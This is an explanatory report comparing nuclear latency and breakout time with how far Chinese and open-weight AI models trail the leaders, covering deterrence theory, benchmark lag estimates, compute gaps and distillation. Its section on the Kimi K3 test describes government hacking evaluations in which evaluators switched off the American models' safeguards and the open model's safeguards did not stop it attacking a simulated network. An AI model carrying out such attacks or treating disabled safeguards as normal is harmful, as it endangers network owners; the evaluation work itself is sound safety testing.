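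Breakout time covers only the production of material for a bomb. To have a usable weapon, a country must also turn the material into a working device and fit that device to an aircraft or missile. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, said in March 2023 that Iran would need several months after producing the material to make a weapon. Breakout time is also counted from a decision to build a bomb, which the country may never make. In March 2025, when Iran's breakout time was a week or two, the American intelligence agencies told Congress that they did not think Iran was building a bomb.

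### How a state might use a bomb it has not built

In 1977 General Ivan Kukoč of Yugoslavia, which had a small plant for separating plutonium, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He added that whether this happened depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann (2024) opens *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his book *Influence Without Arms*, with this threat. Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something because it would regret the consequences. Fuhrmann thinks a country without a bomb can do this in three ways:

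- It can threaten to build one. President Nasser of Egypt said in 1961 that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel did. Fuhrmann calls this deterrence by proliferation, and the punishment is simply that the rival must live with another nuclear power.
- It can threaten to build a bomb after an attack and then use it, which he calls deterrence by delayed attack.
- It can leave rivals unsure whether it has one already, or deterrence by doubt. Before the ground war of 1991 the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device. Iraq had in fact started a crash programme and hoped for a weapon by April.

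The American-led coalition attacked Iraq anyway, and won in February. Fuhrmann accepts that latent deterrence often fails, and traces the failures to three problems.

The most obvious problem with deterring an attack by being able to build a bomb is delay. An attacker may not think far enough ahead to worry about a bomb that does not exist yet. It may also expect to win before the bomb is ready, as Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939. And a leader who expects to be out of office when the punishment comes will care less about it. Fuhrmann argues that an enrichment or reprocessing plant that rivals know about helps, because it shortens the wait and makes them think about the bomb. He compares Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s. Belgium could plausibly have built a bomb first, but it had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974 and there is no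 sign that anyone worried about a Belgian bomb. Argentina was actively working on enrichment, and other governments did worry.

Rivals may also doubt a country's threat to build a bomb, because building one is expensive and may bring sanctions, and the country can carry out the threat only once. They are more likely to believe it if the stakes are high. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody expected Japan to go nuclear over it. But during the Falklands War in 1982, American officials thought a humiliating defeat would make an Argentine bomb "virtually guaranteed".

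The remaining problem is that latency can provoke the attack it is supposed to prevent, or push a rival into building its own bomb. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants. A country can reduce both risks through restraint, by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, letting inspectors in, and avoiding work that has no civilian use, such as preparing a test site. Restraint also keeps the threat to build a bomb effective, because a rival that expects the bomb whatever it does has no reason to hold back. But the more convincingly a country shows that it has no bomb, the less it can gain from rivals' doubt about whether it has one.

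Latency may also help a country bargain. According to Volpe's *Threatening Proliferation* (2018), American intelligence noticed in 1975 that several allies had been trying to get concessions from Washington by raising the prospect of building their own bombs. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea wanted more military help, and Japan wanted the return of Okinawa, which the United States had held since the Second World War.

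Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that latency works best as bargaining leverage for countries with a moderate amount of it. A country far from a bomb cannot seriously threaten to build one, and a country very close to a bomb cannot convincingly promise to stop. His 2023 book develops the argument by comparing Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, and places the limits of this middle range around the ability to make fissile material, according to New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"*.

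Fuhrmann disagrees with Volpe about where the danger begins. He thinks being closer to a bomb is generally better as long as the country can still reassure others, and that treaties and inspections make this possible even for a country with large plants. They probably disagree partly because they focus on different kinds of countries. Volpe studies countries demanding something new, which have to promise to stop once they get it. Fuhrmann is mainly interested in countries that want to be left alone, which have to make a similar promise, but it may be easier to believe from a country that isn't asking for anything.

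### What the data show

In an early statistical test, Fuhrmann and Tkach added latency to an existing model of why one country starts a militarised dispute with another, which can mean anything from a threat of force to an invasion. Their data covered pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000. Latent countries were nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a dispute. They also seemed 77% more likely to start one, but this effect disappeared once Fuhrmann and Tkach controlled for which countries were actively trying to build weapons. They called their findings preliminary and said they had found a correlation, not necessarily a cause.

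Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, came to the opposite conclusion, that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence." They also used measures of latency and a range of military and bargaining outcomes, but with a different research design and with violent disputes as the military outcome. They found no significant sign that latency protected a country from these disputes, and found that the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on latent states.

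Both results could be right if latency discourages threats and shows of force but not actual violence. That would fit poorly with Fuhrmann's theory that latency works mainly when the stakes are high, since the effect should then be easiest to see in violent disputes. But such disputes are rare, so a study could miss a real effect.

Fuhrmann replies that earlier studies, including his own, tested whether latency works in general, not when it works, and grouped Japan with Saddam Hussein's Iraq. In *Reaping Rewards*, Fuhrmann (2024) presents a new analysis of what changed after countries became latent, using a design meant to get closer to cause and effect. It covers fatal disputes, international crises, how far rivals' foreign policies moved together, and American troop deployments. He also wrote twenty case studies of what leaders believed.

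The effects of nuclear latency depend on restraint. Fuhrmann (2025) reports in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that latent countries with restrained programmes had fewer crises, policies closer to their rivals', more American troops if they were allies, and rivals that were less likely to go nuclear. Countries racing for a bomb got less reliable protection and risked preventive attack and arms races.

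This test is more careful than the earlier ones, but it depends heavily on the definition of "restrained". Fuhrmann calls a programme unrestrained when the leadership has decided to build a bomb, has made this a high national priority with broad domestic support, and does not intend to change course. A government deciding whether to attack has to guess at these things, though historians can often establish them from archives decades later.

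### Japan and Iran

Japan is the favorite example of supporters of latent deterrence. It has large plants for making fissile material and already owns tonnes of separated plutonium. It has also accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear sites, and hardly anyone thinks it is trying to build a bomb. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan could build at least a crude bomb within a year. Other analysts' estimates range from less than six months to two years.

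Satoshi Morimoto, a former Japanese defence minister, credited Japan's latency with "very great defensive deterrent functions". As US vice president, Joe Biden told Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if China did not help to restrain North Korea.

It is much less clear that latency has kept Japan safe. Its defence treaty with the United States and the American troops on its soil would probably discourage an attack even if it had no plutonium. Japan's leverage over Washington also depends on who is in office there. Trump has spoken in favour of a Japanese bomb, and Fuhrmann points out that the threat to build one would be useless against an American government that wanted it. The Japanese case does show that a country can stay close to a bomb for decades without frightening its neighbours into attacking. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*,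 Fuhrmann (2026) still ranks Japan with Germany and the Netherlands as the countries best placed to benefit from latency.

Iran's leaders have hoped for similar benefits. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president, said in 2005 that attacking Iran would be "foolhardy" once it had mastered the production of nuclear fuel. In 2012 a former Iranian nuclear negotiator called the enrichment programme a "virtual deterrent". But Iran had built its enrichment plant at Natanz in secret until it was exposed in 2002. American intelligence knew about another secret plant, under a mountain at Fordow, for three years before the United States revealed it in 2009. This secrecy made it hard for Iran to reassure anyone afterwards.

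Mehta and Whitlark judged in 2017 that latency would do Iran more harm than good, even under the JCPOA. In April 2025, Fuhrmann was more hopeful that it could help Iran. He warned that many American and Israeli officials thought Iran was determined to build a bomb and that some wanted to attack. But he thought Iran might still deter them, since it could hide or move its centrifuges and uranium and then race for a weapon.

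Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing senior officers and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers struck nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back by one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching again within months. In early July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, and in late September Britain, France and Germany restored the United Nations sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted. In November the IAEA reported that it had been unable to check the stock of highly enriched uranium for five months.

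On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second, larger air campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire in April paused the fighting. This war was about more than enrichment, so it is weaker evidence about latency than the attacks of 2025.

The simplest reading of these events favours Mehta and Whitlark, since Iran's latency brought it sanctions and then two wars. The events also count against one of Fuhrmann's arguments, that operating plants are hard to attack because they are spread out, protected, and might release radioactive material if bombed, since Iran's plants had all three features and were still attacked.

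Fuhrmann can answer that Iran failed his test of restraint, at least in the eyes of the countries that mattered. But American intelligence agencies had said only three months earlier that Iran was not building a weapon, so by his own definition the programme was probably restrained and those countries misjudged it. If restraint counts only when a rival believes in it, the theory is hard to refute, because any attack can be explained by saying that the rival did not believe in it.

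Latency may also have delayed the attack. More than twenty years passed between the exposure of Natanz and the first open Israeli raid on Iranian nuclear sites, and Israeli governments discussed a strike for much of that time. Other things may explain the delay, including Iran's missiles, its allies on Israel's borders and American reluctance. By the time Israel attacked, it had badly weakened Hezbollah, the strongest of those allies, and Iran's breakout time was shorter than ever.

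### What makes it possible to stop short

A country can stay latent for decades only because of particular features of nuclear weapons. One is that a given design needs a fixed amount of fissile material, which progress elsewhere does not raise. A country that could have built a simple bomb in 1999 can still build it now, and it would still destroy a city. Latency therefore keeps most of its value even if the country does nothing.

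Another is that the bottleneck is well known. To judge how close a country is to a bomb, governments look for enrichment and reprocessing plants, as the CIA already did in 1958, when it named France, Canada and Sweden as the only countries without the bomb that could get one within five years. Such plants are not always easy to find. On the eve of the 1991 war, an Iraqi scientist buried centrifuge parts under a rose bush in his garden. But the parts could not enrich uranium while buried, and a plant that could supply an arsenal is much harder to conceal.

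Inspectors can measure what goes into enrichment and reprocessing plants and what comes out. About half of the world's plants of these types were under international inspection at the end of 2012. Inspection made a year of breakout time valuable in 2015 because other governments would probably learn of a dash for the bomb early enough to respond. It also lets a country that doesn't intend to build a bomb prove it. After the strikes of June 2025, inspectors returned that August to undamaged Iranian sites such as the Bushehr power station, but they could not get into Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan. Outsiders therefore had to estimate Iran's breakout time without knowing how much of the enriched uranium survived or where it was.

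Finally, knowing how to make fissile material is much easier than making it. The principles of the centrifuge are not secret, but of the eighteen countries that tried to enrich uranium this way, only seven succeeded. They took ten years on average to get a first demonstration plant working and fifteen to build a large one, though Iran took twenty-one. This gives rivals many years to notice, object or offer something in exchange for stopping.

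More countries may now want to enrich uranium for ordinary commercial reasons. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that other governments are considering enrichment plants of their own in case supplies fail, and argues that this need not mean they want weapons. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) also expected latency to spread, because the international rules against nuclear weapons allow countries to enrich uranium for peaceful use.

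## How far behind the leading AI models are the followers?

Researchers usually measure how far an AI developer trails the leader by how long ago a leading model could first do what the developer's best model does now. They measure back from the present because a trailing developer has no definite future event to measure towards, as there is with breakout time. Most estimates fall between three and ten months.

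### Counting backwards and counting forwards

The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first had the follower's current capability. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to match the leader's current best model. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate. If the leader has just made a jump, the forward-looking lag is probably longer. Nobody can measure it until the follower has caught up to that model.

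*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking tests that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on models including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones requiring at least ten years' experience in computer security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, so its backward-looking lag was four months.

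AISI also runs simulated company networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it cannot sustain a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

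In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, four months behind, open-weight models had already gone two months without matching Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01 (2026), fits trend lines to the scores of the best Chinese and American models. The lines give a backward-looking lag of six months. Extending them, the post forecasts that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its release, with a range of about nine to fourteen months. The forecast relies on straight trend lines, and the score for Mythos Preview is itself an estimate, converted from a different index that Anthropic publishes.

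### The main estimates

Most of the other figures come from two American organisations, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Both combine many benchmarks into a single score using item response theory, a method from exam marking that gives each model an ability, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The estimates are the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The Epoch Capabilities Index also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones.

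In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated until then. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

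The table sets this result beside AISI's and those from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and its other pages.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | data to December 2025 | Best US and Chinese models since 2023, on the Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best closed and open-weight models, same index | 3 months (about 7 points) |
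| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models since January 2026, same index | 4 months (8 points) |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Closed and open-weight models, on a test with photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Closed models and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on a hacking index | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | US models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months |
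| AISI | tests from 2025 | Closed models and open-weight models released January to September 2025, hacking only | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Closed models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4–7 months |

Some rows compare countries and others compare open-weight with closed models. The two comparisons now give similar results, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How far behind are open models*, by the team behind the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, found that excluding non-Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference to the lag from July 2024 onwards. Before then, the Chinese models alone were notably further behind.

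A lag in months also doesn't show how much weaker the follower is. Epoch AI describes the 8-point gap it found as similar to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover that distance, yet the average lag over the same 8 points is four months. The gap in points is probably a better measure of how much worse the best open-weight model is. On the furniture test, for example, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so at a steady pace a model seven months behind would score about 36 percentage points lower.

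### The joint test of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of them. Many people concluded that China had caught up.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, tested the model on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model has to write code that exploits it, and earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to being able to run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage in 41 attempts, while the strongest models did so 20 times on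 average.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated company networks. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten tries. Four closed models had already done this, and the best two succeed in six and seven tries out of ten.

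The single success may matter more to a defender than the average. If the true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who can keep trying has a better than even chance of getting through within seven tries. But ten runs are too few to be sure of that rate, and the simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because nobody defends it and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

The institutes had switched off the safeguards on the American models so that the models would not refuse to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The test compares Kimi K3 with the best models of the day, not with older models it might equal, so the results show the size of the gap in performance but not how many months it represents. The results are also preliminary and cover only hacking, which Moonshot's 35 benchmarks had left out.

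### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, trails the leading models range from two to eight months. CAISI calculates that the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish put the model level with American models about two months old. DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper that the model trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. AISI found a lag of five months on its short hacking tasks, and CAISI found eight months on its own tests.

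Much of this difference probably comes from whether the test questions are public. A developer can train on public questions, either deliberately or because copies turn up in text collected from the internet. It can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known benchmark goes up. The WeirdML team compared 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For each one, they measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of its scores in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The best open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

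The gap measured on private tests may be somewhat too high. People who run these tests don't want to send their questions to a Chinese company, so they often use another firm that hosts the model, and these firms sometimes run it slightly wrong. Some private benchmarks have also leaked a little to the developers of closed models, which would raise the leaders' scores. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek's model itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. It still found an eight-month gap, so faulty hosting is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The WeirdML team suspects that the gap in ordinary work is even wider, because the big American companies have more customers to learn from, but they call this speculation.

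The measured gap also depends on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model through, for example, better instructions, better software tools or more attempts. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. When a company tests its rivals, it can underestimate the leading models instead. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI placed the same model six to seven months behind. Z.ai may only have had the public versions of the American models, whose safeguards block some hacking tasks, which could explain part of the difference.

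The measured lag also depends on the choice of index. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, gives 58% of the weight in its index to agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, and to short programming problems. scaling01 found Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on this index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on an estimate of its Epoch score. One reason for the difference is that the Epoch index includes very hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Each lag is a range because models are released at intervals and their scores seldom match exactly. Kimi K3's estimated Epoch score fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so scaling01 counted back to the release dates of both.

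A model can match the leaders in one field and be well behind in another. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. The model scored 93% on a mathematics competition where GPT-5 scored 92%. On fixing real software, it scored 56%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4, which was then more than five months old.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

All these estimates count from a model's release, but its developer had it earlier. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and the company announced it on 7 April. If the count began in February, the forecast time for a Chinese model to match it would rise from eleven months to more than twelve.

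*GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, calls it "very, very likely" that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better models internally than Z.ai or Moonshot do. American companies tend to test a model for months before releasing it. Chinese developers use those months to keep improving their own models, then release them quickly. The article calls this the biggest reason Chinese models look so close to the frontier.

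The true lag equals the measured lag, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. If the measured lag is seven months, and the American company waited two months and the Chinese company two weeks, the true lag is eight and a half months. Outsiders seldom know either delay, so they cannot make this correction reliably, but it would probably lengthen most of the estimates in the table. The correction would grow if American companies became more cautious about releasing their models. In July 2026 scaling01 thought they already had, because of legal uncertainty over models with dangerous skills.

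The missing time matters less to people who defend computer networks against ordinary criminals. They need to know how long it will be before anyone can download a model as capable as those now on sale, and release dates are the right dates for measuring that.

### Is the gap growing?

Researchers disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The WeirdML team found that it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The Decoder reached the same conclusion from CAISI's May 2026 chart in *China is falling behind in the AI race*. But AISI found that the gap in hacking skills had narrowed, from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

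Changes of a month or two in the estimated lag are hard to distinguish from noise. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148 to 159. The top of that range is almost as high as the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model in the data. Some of this error probably affects all models alike and cancels out when they are compared, but the rise from three months to four in Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag is still weak evidence that the gap is widening.

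In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a projection that Chinese models' lag behind American ones, estimated at three to six months in September, could grow to nine months if new restrictions held. These were tighter American rules on renting out chips and new obstacles to distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, then scored 65, and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. That is a large gap, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed how it calculates the index, adding some tests on which Chinese models do badly.

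Estimates from December don't yet show an effect from the restrictions. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. Both are close to Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023. The effect may take longer to appear, since a model released in December depends partly on chips and data its developer obtained months before.

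Chinese accounts often describe a much narrower gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the English-language state newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell from 15% early in the year to about 3% by October. It also quotes Zhang Yaqin, head of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, who thinks China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. Epoch AI's estimate of the past gap is smaller than Zhang's, at no more than 14 months since 2023, but its estimate of the current gap is larger.

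A small difference in scores can correspond to a lag of many months, especially when both models are near the top of a test. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. But on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An average weighted towards mathematics could make the two models look almost equal.

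Not all Chinese experts claim that the gap is narrow. China Daily also quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, who says that Chinese models have similar basic abilities but are weaker at demanding reasoning and using software tools. According to Egypt Independent, Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Z.ai, told a meeting in Beijing that the gap "may be widening". Remarks like his, and DeepSeek's admission that it trails by three to six months, deserve some extra weight because companies have little reason to understate how good their models are.

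### Seven months and forty-nine

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers take an average of seven months to match an American model, one seventh as long.

But the two numbers measure different things. The Soviet figure is the time it took to reach a fixed milestone, which did not change as the American program advanced after Trinity. The AI figure is how far followers trail a leader that keeps improving, so a Chinese company can match last winter's American model and be no closer to the frontier than before.

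A closer match for the Soviet figure would be the time between one important model and the first rival to equal it. If that model is Mythos Preview, scaling01's forecast implies a lag of eleven months from its release, or a little over twelve from the day Anthropic's staff first had it. That is longer than most of the lags in the table, but only about a quarter of the Soviet one. Mythos Preview is a less obvious threshold than the first bomb, since a slightly weaker model can do most of the same things.

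One can also treat the Soviet Union as following a leader that kept advancing. Measured by nuclear stockpile, it lagged the United States for decades after 1949.

A month's lead also represents more progress in AI than it did in the nuclear race. According to scaling01, the length of the programming tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a person would need for them, doubles about every four months. A leader seven months ahead can therefore handle tasks about 3.4 times (2^(7/4)) as long as the follower can. If the trend held for 49 months, a leader that far ahead could handle tasks almost 5,000 times as long. During the 49 months of its nuclear monopoly, the United States went from its first test to about 170 bombs.

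## How do followers catch up with far less computing power?

Chinese developers stay about seven months behind the best American models with a small fraction of the American developers' computing power. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A copied nuclear bomb, by contrast, needed about as much plutonium as the original.

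### How large the compute gap is

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute vary from about 5 to 1 up to 50 to 1, mostly because they count different things. The 16 to 1 figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk describes it as the ratio between the top American laboratories and the Chinese ones, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

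The ratio seems to be lower between whole countries. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had about five times as much compute as China in 2025, and that China had some 15% of the world's total. That fits a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025, cited by Just Security, which put the US share at about 74%. But no country trains a model with all its chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%, so Google had some fifteen times as much as DeepSeek and OpenAI had five to ten times as much.

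80,000 Hours applies the figure of 16 to the United States and China as whole countries. It seems more likely that the figure describes their leading companies than that the national gap has roughly tripled since 2025. 80,000 Hours also says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. That ratio counts only new production. China's stock is much larger than its own factories could have supplied, because most of it is American chips that Chinese companies bought, rented or smuggled.

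RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a chip shortage also hurts a whole industry more than it hurts any single training run. A company can save its chips for its most important model by running fewer experiments and serving fewer customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for its comparable model, o1.

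### What compute alone would predict

Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the step before. The length of a lead therefore depends on how many doublings separate the two sides, and a ratio of 16 is only four doublings. IFP looked at how capabilities had risen with compute in the past and concluded that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. That makes each doubling worth about three and a quarter months:

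lag ≈ 3.25 × log₂(*R*)

where *R* is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. A good part of the puzzle disappears here, since nobody should have expected a company with a sixteenth of the chips to be many years behind. What remains is the difference between 13 months and the seven that Epoch AI measures.

The calculated lag is sensitive to *R*. A ratio of 10 gives about 11 months, and a ratio of 5 gives seven and a half. If the national ratio were the right one, compute would explain the whole measured lag, leaving nothing to attribute to copying. The company ratio is the better choice because companies train the models, but it varies a good deal with the companies compared.

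The formula also implies that a year of progress at the frontier is equivalent to using about 13 times as much compute. That factor presumably includes better methods as well as more chips. The 13-month figure therefore seems to depend on followers always having methods as good as the leader's current ones, which they must either invent or borrow.

### Inventing methods and borrowing them

In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho considers three ways a company can make up for a lack of compute: inventing better methods, copying its rivals' methods, or using its rivals' models. He asks whether each helps the company with less compute more than the one with more, because if both gain equally, a ten-fold gap in compute remains.

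A shortage of compute pushes companies to use it more efficiently, and a company with small training runs loses less money when an unusual idea fails. One well-known result is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which lets a model store a compressed record of the text it has already read. But testing ideas takes compute, and AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments. Rich companies also pay researchers more. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, which is still about half as much after adjusting for prices in China. The biggest ideas, including the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. If anything, Ho expects the companies with the most compute to innovate faster.

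Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee on competition with China, puts more weight on Chinese research. He notes that American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese papers, and that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at leading AI conferences in 2022. His evidence shows that Chinese laboratories can invent, which Ho does not deny, but not that they invent faster. Chinese laboratories also publish much of their work, so American companies can use it too.

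Spillover, in which followers copy leaders' methods, is easier to document. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months from limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less compute. Ho mentions the "four minute mile" effect, in which one runner's success persuades others that they can do it too. Soviet physicists similarly knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible.

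Even a follower that learned the leader's method on the day of release would have to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep working during that time. Working out which details matter takes more time and compute. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still need to do their own research despite borrowing from others. Researchers and ideas also move in both directions between leaders and followers. Ho doubts that spillovers favour the follower by anything like a factor of ten.

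Developers can buy some of what they need, and waiting often lowers the price. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or sets of tasks with automatically checked results. Sellers often offer the same goods more widely some months later, for far less. ChinaTalk gives the hypothetical example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits and pays a tenth of the price. The laboratory that waits gets the same training and can spend the savings on something else. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* attributes much of the Chinese lag to the time it takes for exclusive contracts to end and for Chinese companies to buy the inputs and train on them. It also reports a view that DeepSeek's open releases give other Chinese companies a near-frontier model to start from,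 so that they only have to do the later stages of training.

AI models also help build other AI models by writing code and helping to run experiments. A Chinese engineer with access to a good American model would benefit from this, but the leader's staff get better models sooner and can run many more copies. Ho thinks the benefit so far is noticeable but not decisive. If it grows, it could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of compute stays the same.

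### How distillation works

The remaining way to catch up is distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the weaker one as the student. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a skill, such as repairing software, and collects a large number of problems that require it.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. It discards bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
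4. It trains the student to produce the answers that are left.

A model writes one token at a time (a word or a piece of one), and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In the last step of distillation, the training procedure adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the problem, *y*ₜ is the teacher's token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the student gave to that token. The sum is large when the student gave the teacher's answer a low probability. In the original technique, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published in 2015, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible output at each step. A company that sells access to a closed model doesn't reveal these, so rivals have to train on the text alone.

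The method takes little compute because another developer has already done the search for solutions. American developers now use more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a hard problem many times, a checker grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the compute goes to the attempts, many of which fail. The student model doesn't have to repeat them, because it is trained only on solutions that worked.

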